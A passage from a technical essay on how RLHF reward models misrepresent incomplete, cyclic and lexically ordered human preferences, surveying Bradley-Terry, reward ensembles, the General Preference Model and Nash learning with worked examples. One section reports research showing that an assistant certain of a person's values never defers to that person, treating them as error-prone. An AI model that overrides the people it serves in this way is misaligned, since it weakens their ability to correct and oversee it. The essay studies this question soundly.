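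A real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. As Chang points out, these relations correspond to better, worse and equally good, so a model that gives each option one number cannot represent a fourth relation. A reward model therefore always ranks or ties a pair, however hard the annotators found the comparison.

We can represent an unranked pair with several utility functions, each of which gives every option a number. One option is better only if every function gives it a higher number. Suppose we score the two responses about the illness for candour and comfort, in that order. A scores (3, 1) and B scores (1, 3). A+, which is slightly more candid and slightly kinder than A, scores (3.2, 1.1). The annotator thinks any weight on candour between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on comfort.

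| Weight on candour | Value of A | Value of B | Value of A+ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.94 | B, A+, A |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 | A+, then A and B tied |
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.36 | A+, A, B |

A+ beats A at every weight, so it is better. But neither A nor A+ beats B at every weight or loses to B at every weight, so both stay unranked against B. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

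The economist Robert Aumann developed utility theory without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can still give the higher number to whichever option a person prefers. But a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options the person can't rank. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent such preferences exactly. Given standard assumptions about continuity and independence, a person considers one gamble at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value.

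Joshua Gert proposed giving each item a range of values and ranking one item above another if its whole range lies above the other's. This rule fails because a range doesn't record which weight produced which value. In the table, A ranges from 1.80 to 2.20 and A+ from 1.94 to 2.36. A+ is better at every weight, but the ranges overlap, so the rule leaves the two unranked. Chang rejects the rule for breaking basic axioms of comparability.

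### What the Bradley-Terry model predicts

Suppose annotators choose A+ over A 95% of the time and split evenly between A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the even split gives A and B the same score, and the 95% rate puts A+ ahead of A by the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. A+ therefore leads B by the same amount, and the model predicts that annotators will choose A+ over B 95% of the time. If annotators find A+ and B incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, they will choose A+ about 50% of the time.

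A developer who never compares A+ with B will not discover the error. Tuning at τ = 0.5 will then multiply the language model's odds of A+ over B by 361, although no annotator thinks A+ is better than B.

Comparing all three pairs equally often exposes the misfit but doesn't fix it. The best-fitting scores then give these predictions:

| Pair | Annotators' choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
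| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

B now scores 0.66 above A, although annotators split evenly between A and B. The model has to place B on the same scale as A and A+, and the midpoint between A and A+ gives the smallest total error.

However, the annotators' choices don't prove that the responses are incommensurable. A+ is nearly a copy of A with improvements on both counts, so anyone can see that it is better. B is harder to compare with A+ because it is so different. Suppose annotators do have a complete ranking, with A+ worth 2.15 and A and B worth 2 each, but make much larger errors when comparing dissimilar responses. If these errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.09 when comparing A+ with A and 1.2 when comparing A+ with B, annotators will choose A+ over A 95% of the time and A+ over B 55% of the time.

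It would take about 400 judgements of the same pair to put 55% two standard errors from 50%. A more practical test is to keep improving A in small steps. If annotators only make errors, they should choose the improved version more often with each step. If they pick arbitrarily between incommensurable options, the split should stay near 50% until the improvement is large enough to make A clearly better. These patterns are idealised, and someone who finds a comparison hard may both make errors and pick arbitrarily.

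### Three explanations for one choice

Wang argues that we cannot tell from choice data whether a choice was hard. Suppose he chooses to visit Lisbon, which is cheaper, instead of Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. He may simply prefer Lisbon. He may find the cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily. Or he may find the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking about it. An AI system trained on his choice receives the same data in all three cases.

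This is clearly true of a single label. To see whether more labels would help, suppose an annotator who chose B over A judges that pair again and then compares B with A+.

| Explanation for choosing B over A | Same pair again | B against A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference for B | B | B |
| A and B equally good | Either | A+ |
| Incommensurable, arbitrary pick | Either | Either |
| Hard at first, then settled on B | B | B |

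Repeated choices can therefore separate arbitrary picking from a clear preference, and the small improvement can separate it from a tie. These tests can't distinguish an annotator who always preferred B from one who came to prefer it, unless the developer also recorded the annotator's earlier hesitation. This difference hardly matters for predicting the annotator's next choice, but it matters more when the developer wants to apply the judgement to a user who might have settled the same question the other way.

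Arbitrary choices can also look like clear preferences in this test, because an annotator may always take the response on the left, or may remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Developers can shuffle the order of the responses and leave a long gap between the two judgements, but this makes the data more expensive.

Ordinary preference data don't allow such a test, because most pairs get one label and developers pool labels from many people. Suppose half the annotators give candour a weight of 0.7 and firmly prefer both A and A+ to B, while the other half give it 0.3 and firmly prefer B to both. Everyone prefers A+ to A. The pooled choices split evenly for both A against B and A+ against B, just as they would if every annotator were picking arbitrarily.

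Wang accepts that enough high-quality data could in principle teach an AI system to reproduce human responses to hard choices. His argument is therefore a strong criticism of the data developers usually collect, but it doesn't show that carefully designed comparisons would be useless. Wang also rejects the common shortcut of treating a model's uncertainty about what to choose as a sign that the choice is hard. A model may give each option a 50% chance because the options are tied, because it lacks information or because the options are incommensurable.

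### How forced choice makes people look erratic

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ask how a person with several utility functions would appear to an AI system that models them as having only one. They assume that a person forced to choose between incomparable options combines the functions using a weight that varies a little each time.

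In the example, let the weight on candour vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The annotator chooses A+ when the weight is above 0.463, which happens about 64% of the time, and B otherwise. They will therefore sometimes reverse their choice when they see the same pair again, which looks like a mistake to anyone who assumes a single fixed ranking.

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two utility functions, here candour and comfort. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which option x exceeds option y on each, t the average weight on u₁, and s the standard deviation of that weight. Benavoli and colleagues show that the chance of choosing x is approximately

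Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (s · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve very similar to the logistic function. The top of the fraction is the average difference in value, and the bottom acts as the size of the annotator's error. For A+ against A, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.1 times s. For A+ against B, they are 2.2 and −1.9, so the error is 4.1 times s, or 41 times as large. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes errors of the same size for both pairs.

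The annotator in this model never chooses a response that is worse in both candour and comfort. Their choices also carry some information, because the 64% share for A+ shows that the improvement made a difference, whereas tossing a coin would have left the share at 50%. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight varies and do not measure it, so their result shows how a reasonable person could look erratic but doesn't show how often annotators do.

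The paper then considers an AI assistant that can act on its own, do nothing or defer to the person it is helping. If the assistant is certain what the person values but thinks the person makes random errors, deferring is never the best action, since the person might choose the worse option. Forced choices can make a person appear to err at random. In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy preferences, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

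The result depends on the assistant being certain. Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant that keeps track of its uncertainty may defer even to someone who makes errors. They also prove that if people can report that options are incomparable, and are otherwise rational, no other action beats deferring on all of the person's utility functions at once. This guarantee is weak, because when the functions conflict, several actions may be unbeaten in this sense. The model also describes an assistant deciding whether to accept supervision, which is a different task from a reward model scoring chatbot responses.

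### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experiments by economists as evidence of incomplete preferences. In one, published in 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked participants to choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or to leave the choice to chance. A person who is exactly indifferent should stop leaving it to chance as soon as one bet improves. Some participants continued to do so as the known odds changed. This fits incomplete preferences, but it also fits a taste for randomising, and the experimenters considered both explanations.

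Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) let participants leave pairs of gambles unranked. A substantial minority did so, though not often. When participants had to choose, their choices became less consistent, as Benavoli and colleagues' model would predict.

Both experiments used gambles for money, which have far fewer qualities to weigh than two long answers about an illness. People might have incomplete preferences more often when they judge text, but these experiments can't show how much more often. They do show that ordinary participants can use a response option other than "this one" or "that one".

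### Ties and "cannot compare" answers

The simplest remedy is to let annotators call a tie. Bansal and colleagues found that ties are common when the format allows them. But annotators may call a tie because they think the responses are equally good, because they can't tell which is better, or because the responses are incommensurable.

Even with a tie label, the reward model still scores every response on a single scale. If training treats a tie as half a win for each response, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. A tie between A and B then has the same effect as an even split, and A+ must still score as far above B as it does above A. A developer could instead leave tied pairs out of training, but the network would still score A+ and B, and the gap between them would depend on what it learned from other pairs.

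Ties are more useful for diagnosis. An annotator may call a tie because they have a single ranking but can't detect small differences in value. In the example, A+ is worth 0.15 more than either A or B if candour and comfort have equal weight. An annotator who can't detect a difference of 0.15 should therefore call both pairs a tie. If they reliably choose A+ over A but call A+ and B a tie, a fixed limit on what they can detect doesn't explain the result, though a limit that depends on how similar the responses are still could.

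Another option is to add a separate "cannot compare" answer. Wang doubts this would work at scale. He argues that few people know the concept of incommensurability, and that using the answer correctly would require them to distinguish it from uncertainty and indifference. A developer could hire experts who understand the difference, but a small group of them would not represent the public.

There is good reason not to ask annotators for a philosophical diagnosis of why they cannot rank options, but they may not need to give one. Benavoli and colleagues describe data in which a person chooses one option from a set or keeps several. They simulated 100 such choices among 60 items, using two hidden utility functions. Their method recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. Text would be much harder, because the simulated person followed the assumed rule perfectly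 and each item was just a point on a line. The researchers also gave the method the number of functions.

An annotator who keeps both responses could then compare a slightly improved version of one with the other. If the annotator now prefers the improved version, the original pair was close to a tie. If the annotator still keeps both, the pair may be incommensurable. Annotators only have to make another ordinary comparison, not apply an unfamiliar concept, though someone has to write the improved version and check that it is better.

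### Ensembles that must agree

Wang's own proposal is to replace the single reward model with an ensemble of reward models, each giving slightly different weights to the same objectives. The idea draws on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. The ensemble ranks one option above another only if every model does. If every model scores the options equally, they are tied. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard.

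In the example, an ensemble of two models, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on candour, gives the right results. Both models rank A+ above A, but they disagree about how either option compares with B. Real ensembles would cost more to run than a single model. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual exploration and does not test it.

The main difficulty is choosing the weights. If they range from 0.47 to 0.53, the ensemble still does not rank A and B, but it now ranks A+ above B. If they range from 0 to 1, it ranks two responses only when one is at least as good as the other on both qualities, so it would not rank A against a response that scores (0, 1.1). That response has no candour and barely more comfort than A, and few annotators would hesitate to reject it.

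Small improvements could help set the range of reasonable weights. Suppose the annotator can't rank A+ against B but prefers a much better version of A, scoring (3.6, 1.5), to B. That version beats B at any weight above 0.366, while A+ needs a weight above 0.463. The lowest weight the annotator considers reasonable therefore lies between 0.366 and 0.463. Improving B instead would give similar limits on the highest weight. This assumes that the developer can measure candour and comfort and that the annotator combines them as a weighted sum.

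Engineers also train ensembles to detect when a reward model's score is uncertain. The models in those ensembles may disagree because they were trained on different data or started from different random settings, and more data may bring them into agreement. Wang's models should keep disagreeing even with unlimited data, because each represents a reasonable way to weigh the objectives. A developer who sees only that an ensemble disagrees can't tell whether to collect more labels or accept that the options can't be ranked.

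### A system has to answer anyway

Even if a developer represents incomplete preferences carefully, a chatbot still has to respond. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the system must then weight the competing values, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a person. Weighting the values brings back the single scale. In his view, breaking ties arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values, and asking a person every time becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

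Wang also lists deliberation as a way to resolve the choice. Sartre's student might have deliberated until he came to prefer one option, changing himself in the process. An AI system that did the same would have to revise its own objectives. Wang knows of no technique that lets AI systems do this as people do, and he warns that it could lead them to pursue goals that people do not share.

Aumann's result provides a better defence of the single score. If a score matches every preference a person actually has, they will never consider another available response better than the highest-scoring one. The score will rank some pairs that the person can't, but either response in such a pair is an acceptable choice. A single score can therefore work for producing one answer, even when preferences are incomplete. Such a score is difficult to find, however, because forced choices can distort the scores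 of responses that annotators do rank, as the fit to A, B and A+ showed.

Following a single score also prevents a system from ending up with a draft it ranks below the one it started with. Suppose a chatbot without such a score accepts any revision that is not worse than the previous version. It could replace A+ with B, because neither is better, and then replace B with A for the same reason, even though A is worse than A+. It can avoid this by remembering its earlier drafts.

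A single score can't show that a choice was hard, which matters when someone else could make the choice. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States. Some policies gave patients in different regions more equal access, while others reduced deaths or transport distances. The researchers eliminated the policies that were worse than another on every count and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. But Wang accepts that a driverless car would defeat its purpose if it handed over to a passenger each time it had to balance safety against progress.

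Chatbots are usually closer to the liver case. A chatbot can ask the user with the dying parent how much they want to know, which takes one more message. It can choose at random between two decent holiday destinations, but that would be a poor way to advise Sartre's student. A chatbot also serves many users, so if a single score slightly favours candour, tuning can lead it to give almost all of them the candid response, even though annotators considered the comforting one just as reasonable. To know when the chatbot should ask instead, developers need to find the prompts on which annotators couldn't choose, and forced comparison labels don't identify them.

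## Preferences that run in a circle

An annotator can have a firm preference on every pair of responses and still not prefer any one response to all the others. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle. No set of scores can match these preferences, because A would need to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

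A group's preferences can form a cycle too, even if every member ranks the responses consistently. The pooled labels may look the same whether the cycle comes from individuals or from combining their rankings. But someone whose own preferences form a cycle may have made a mistake, while the consistent members of the group have not.

### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked students to choose between pairs of these five gambles:

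| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed each chance as a shaded part of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected students to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize. But when comparing gambles a and e, they would notice the difference in chances and pick e. They would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

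Tversky tested 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between the options in each pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced cycles. None of them had noticed, and some asked to see the record of their choices. He found similar cycles when students chose between fictional college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Because he selected his participants, the experiments show that cycles can occur but not how common they are.

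Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Researchers usually count an option as preferred if a person chooses it more than half the time, then check whether these majority choices form a cycle. One problem is that a majority can arise by chance. If a person is equally likely to choose either of two options, there is still about a one in four chance that they will choose the first at least 12 times out of 20.

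A second problem is that people change their minds. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but over many trials they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person always chooses according to some ranking, the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2, however often the ranking changes. The researchers reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were compatible with transitive preferences. Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, because a person with a real cycle who makes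 the wrong choice a third of the time would also pass.

### Majority cycles

The Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century how a group's preferences can run in a circle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

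These choice probabilities match those of the person with changing rankings. If a data set doesn't record who gave each label, a developer can't tell three people who disagree from one person who keeps changing their mind.

### What a single score does with a cycle

Suppose a developer compares the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of those with C, so its average is one half. B and C also average one half. All three responses therefore get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

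With equal scores, the loss is 0.693 on each pair. Raising A's score by 0.5 lowers the loss on A against B to 0.641 but raises it on C against A to 0.807, so the average over the three pairs rises to 0.714. A model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.637. The Bradley-Terry model does no better than one that ignores the responses, and its scores would be the same if annotators had been evenly split on all three pairs.

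Equal scores are a reasonable summary of a balanced cycle, since no response is preferred overall. But the scores are equal only if the developer compares all three pairs equally often. The next table shows what happens when the developer compares C and A less often, while annotators' preferences stay the same.

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Score gap, A to B and B to C | Predicted chance of A over C | Effect of tuning on the odds of A over C, at τ = 0.5 |
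|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 50% | unchanged |
| A tenth as many | 0.52 | 74% | multiplied by 7.9 |
| None | 0.69 | 80% | multiplied by 16 |

In the last row, the comparison between A and C is missing, so the model multiplies the odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and predicts 4 to 1 for A over C. Annotators choose A over C only a third of the time. If a different pair were missing, another response would rank first. Most pairs are missing in real data, so how the developer samples them can determine which response in a cycle ranks first.

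### The General Preference Model

A model can represent cycles if it gives each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which works as follows in its smallest version:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a vector of two numbers, (a, b).
2. For two responses with vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the preference score of the first over the second is a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, which makes the product antisymmetric.
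3. The logistic function σ turns this score into a choice probability.

If both vectors have length 1, the preference score is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. We can place A, B and C on a circle so that the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, and σ(0.866) is 0.70, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives Condorcet's two-thirds. In the trained model, a small extra network sets this scale for each prompt.

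Vectors of the form (r, 1) recover the Bradley-Terry model, because the product of (r₁, 1) and (r₂, 1) is r₁ − r₂, the difference between two scalar rewards.

With longer vectors, the score is the sum of several such products. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any table of preference scores among n responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which develops the method further, traces the mathematics to older generalisations of utility theory that allow cyclic preferences.

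The General Preference Model's main advantage over a model that reads both responses together is that it needs less computation. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of a model that reads pairs, but only 100 runs of the General Preference Model, one per response, followed by some quick arithmetic. Its predictions also don't depend on which response comes first.

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies:

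| Test | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of constructed cycles | 50.0% to 62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, model with 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, model with 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The first row confirms that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences form them. The researchers built the cycles from existing ratings of responses on four criteria. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty again. Ratings on one criterion are numbers, so they can't form a cycle unless the criterion changes partway round. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are above 61%, close to two-thirds, the most any ranking can get right in a cycle of three.

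RewardBench pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt, so a single score could in principle get every pair right. The gains in the last two rows must come from something other than representing cycles, perhaps from more flexible training. They are also the largest gains among the four vector lengths tested.

In 12 matched comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, tuning with the General Preference Model always produced a higher win rate than tuning with Bradley-Terry scores. But it also produced longer responses, and after a correction for length it did worse in 10 of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the General Preference Model may favor comprehensive answers more strongly, though a preference for length would produce the same results.

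### Separating the ranking from the cycle

With two numbers per response, the General Preference Model can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. One response beats another only if the second lies less than 180 degrees ahead of it on the circle. Three responses in a cycle are spread too far around the circle for all of them to lie less than 180 degrees ahead of a fourth. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that can't be represented together with a response that beats everything in it. This matters because a set of responses may include an excellent one and several weak ones that form a cycle.

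One model gives each response a scalar reward and a vector, then compares two responses by adding the gap between their rewards to the antisymmetric product of their vectors. Suppose one excellent response has a reward of 2 and the others have 0. If the product of two vectors is never more than 1, the excellent response leads every rival by at least 1 and wins at least 73% of the time, even if the others form a cycle.

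The method relies on a theorem that splits any table of preference scores into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In the first example where no rewards fit exactly, annotators preferred A to B with probability 0.78, B to C with 0.78, and A to C with 0.83. The log odds are 1.27, 1.27 and 1.59. Rewards of 0.95, 0 and −0.95 for A, B and C give differences of 0.95, 0.95 and 1.90, which form the ranking part. The cyclic part is the remainder, about 0.32 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

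So these preferences have a cyclic part even though they clearly rank the responses A, B, C. "Cyclic part" here means whatever breaks the rule that odds multiply, so a model can improve by learning one even if nobody's preferences run in a circle.

Huang and colleagues report that their model beat both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, for example by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter base model. On synthetic data that mixed rankings with cycles, it learned faster than the General Preference Model and was more accurate. They also tuned language models on the ranking part first and then gradually introduced the cyclic part. The best one reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval, higher than models tuned with the two older methods. Because the tuning schedule changed along with the preference model, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of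 representing cycles.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If responses beat each other in a circle, "the best response" has no clear meaning, and a developer needs a different target for tuning. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as a game. Two players each choose a language model, both models answer the same prompts, and a preference model estimates how often people would prefer the first player's responses. The first player looks for

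the π that maximises the lowest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Every model wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the lowest value can't exceed 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some model achieves it, as long as models can mix responses at random. This model is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and no other model beats it on average.

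In Condorcet's example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. A rival that always answers A ties against A, beats B two-thirds of the time and beats C one-third of the time, so its average win rate is one half. In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalise drift from the starting model, as RLHF does.

They argue that this target represents diverse preferences better than a reward does. In their example, one group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each group is evenly split on the other two pairs, so their combined preferences form Condorcet's cycle. If the third group has 30.3% of people, slightly fewer than either of the others, A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. Maximising that score alone would produce A every time, while the Nash equilibrium produces A and C 34.8% of the time each and B 30.3%.

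The contrast is much weaker when tuning includes the usual penalty. The largest score gap in this example is about 0.06, so at τ = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of the top response over the bottom one by about 1.13. A starting model that produced the three responses equally often would still produce all three.

Nash learning makes more difference when the cycle is lopsided. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, 65%, so it also has the highest Bradley-Terry score. But the Nash equilibrium produces C two-thirds of the time and A only one-sixth, because a rival could beat A by always answering with C. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) criticises this worst-case reasoning as pessimistic. Chatbot users don't choose responses to defeat the chatbot, so it isn't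 obvious why a developer should guard against a rival who does.

To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues generate one response from the current model and another from an opponent. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how often the first response would be preferred to the second. In their preferred method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model.

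The researchers tested Nash-MD on summaries of online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. A version with too much of the starting model in the blend won only 28.4%. The researchers say the test doesn't establish which approach is better, because the two relied on different learned models and the settings had not been optimised.

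A preference model also helps when some pairs are compared more often than others. With enough data, its estimate for C against A depends only on how people judge that pair, not on how often they compare it. But its estimate for a pair that nobody has judged is still a guess.

Nash learning can also be applied without tuning. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses to a prompt, estimates the preferences between them, and calculates how often to give each one. The number of estimates grows with the square of the number of responses, so 16 responses require 120 estimates.

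Whether any of this is worth doing depends on the size of the cyclic part. Koriyama and Liang measure it by the largest error that remains after fitting scores to the table of preference strengths as closely as possible. In the 0.78, 0.78 and 0.83 example, with log-odds as the measure of strength, this error is 0.32. They show that Nash learning based on these strengths gives the same model as RLHF when the error is zero, and that the two differ only slightly when it is small.

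### How common are cycles?

The research on cyclic preference models gives little evidence about how often people's judgements of text form cycles. Huang and colleagues and Munos and colleagues cite Tversky's experiments, and Zhang and colleagues constructed their own examples. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that with three annotators, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, but the proof is about possible rankings rather than real labels. A cycle among hundreds of responses may also involve only poor ones.

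Ordinary preference data can rarely show cycles, because most responses appear in only one comparison, and a cycle needs at least three responses that annotators have all compared with one another. When one annotator ranks several responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, the ranking format rules out cycles in that person's answers.

Even with three labels per triplet, most cycles could be noise. Annotators in Whitfill and Slocum's payment study agreed about as often as they would if each had a 79% chance of picking a particular response. If the true order is A, B, C and each label is correct with that probability, about 17% of triplets would form a cycle by chance. If annotators chose at random, 25% would.

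The results of Munos and colleagues contain a cycle of this sort. One Nash-MD version beat the RLHF baseline 50.1% of the time, the baseline beat a self-play version 51.1% of the time, and the self-play version beat the Nash-MD version 50.1% of the time. These margins are too small to justify a more complicated model.

Voting provides better data on majority cycles. In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies covering 265 elections and found cycles in 25, or about 9%. Even this figure may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. A similar study of language models would need many people to judge all three pairs in each triplet, and each person to repeat their judgements so that individual cycles could be separated from majority ones.

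### Should a reward model remove cycles?

Philosophers and economists often treat a cycle in one person's preferences as a mistake. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might hold C, pay a cent to exchange it for B, another cent for A, and a third to get C back, losing three cents for nothing. The reaction of Tversky's students also suggests that people don't endorse their own cycles. On this view, a scalar reward improves on the labels because it can't reproduce the error.

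The labels don't show which of the three choices was the mistake, because reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking. Equal scores avoid singling one out, but uneven data can lead to scores that do so by accident, as in the example with missing comparisons. It would be better to show the annotator the cycle and ask which choice they want to change.

This defence doesn't apply to majority cycles. Condorcet's three voters have made no mistake, and any ranking of A, B and C contradicts the preferences of two of them on at least one pair. A developer can still treat the responses as equally good, but would be making a decision about fairness.

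Some cycles may disappear when more is recorded about each comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' constructed data, A beats B on honesty and B beats C on helpfulness. If the reward model is given the criterion behind each label, every comparison fits an ordinary ranking on that criterion. A cycle can therefore be a sign of missing context, and a developer should check whether the purpose or standard changed between comparisons before concluding that the preferences themselves are circular.

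### When a majority winner exists

A more limited defence of scalar rewards is that they only need to put the right response at the top. There can be a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, even if those others form a cycle. A developer who needs one good answer might not care how the model ranks the rest.

Bradley-Terry scores follow average win rates, so they don't always put the Condorcet winner first. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each rival, but B gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues argue that this problem is less serious in practice because each pair usually has only one label, so one response has a recorded win rate of 100% against the other. They show that with such data, the fitted reward ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

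When the data include every pair, a Condorcet winner has won all its comparisons, so its average win rate is 100% and no other response can match it. If some pairs are missing, several responses may be undefeated, and we can't tell from the labels which of them would beat the others.

The result also concerns the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the majority's favourite. If a different random annotator judges each pair in the 60/40 example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle, even though every annotator has a consistent ranking.

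Xiao and colleagues recommend collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority verdict, which avoids this problem. But B had the higher average value in that example, so ranking the Condorcet winner first would give users the response that was worse for them on average.

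## Strict priorities between criteria

A person can rank every pair of responses without cycles and still have preferences that no scalar reward represents. This can happen when one criterion has lexical priority over another, meaning that any gain on the first outweighs every gain on the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match.

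An annotator who gives safety lexical priority over helpfulness chooses the safer response however unhelpful it is, and considers helpfulness only when two responses are equally safe. A large weight on safety, by contrast, still lets a big enough gain in helpfulness justify a loss of safety. If one point of safety is worth 1,000 points of helpfulness, a gain of 1,001 points of helpfulness justifies losing a point of safety.

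Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of some people's moral view that we should give any number of people a mild headache rather than kill one innocent person. Benavoli and colleagues suggest a similar strict priority for language models, in which the developer's instructions always take precedence over the user's.

### Debreu's proof

In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent a lexical order on two continuous criteria. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, generalises his argument, which runs as follows for safety and helpfulness:

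1. Suppose a score u does represent the order. At any safety level s, a response with helpfulness 1 is better than one with helpfulness 0, so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0). There is an interval between these two numbers.
2. At a higher safety level t, even the less helpful response is better than both responses at s. The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each safety level has a fraction of its own.
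4. We can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, but we can't do this for all the points on a continuous scale. There are too few fractions to go round, so u can't exist.

The proof uses only two levels of helpfulness, so the difficulty comes from the continuous safety scale. Banerjee shows that the same difficulty arises when the first criterion is a mixture of qualities. For example, a developer might rank responses by the sum of their scores on two qualities and break ties in favour of the more balanced response. No single score represents that order either, although it involves no moral absolute.

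### Scores for whole-number levels

Ratings usually come in steps, and then the proof no longer applies. Suppose safety takes whole-number values and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10. The score

11 × safety + helpfulness

puts every certain outcome in the right order. The least helpful response at safety level 3 scores 33, while the most helpful one at level 2 scores 32. Any weight above 10 would work. Computers also store only finitely many numbers, so Debreu's proof alone doesn't rule out scalar rewards in practice.

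The weight on safety must grow as the safety scale becomes finer. If safety runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, the weight must exceed 1,000. Scores then cover a range of more than 10,000 points, and helpfulness accounts for only 10 of them. A reward model with a typical error of a thousandth of that range could not reliably distinguish a useless response from an excellent one at the same safety level.

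Tuning on this score doesn't fully enforce the priority. The responses that score 33 and 32 differ by 1, so at τ = 0.5 a language model that started with even odds between them will still give the less safe one 12% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring response from a set would follow the priority exactly.

### Why the score fails under risk

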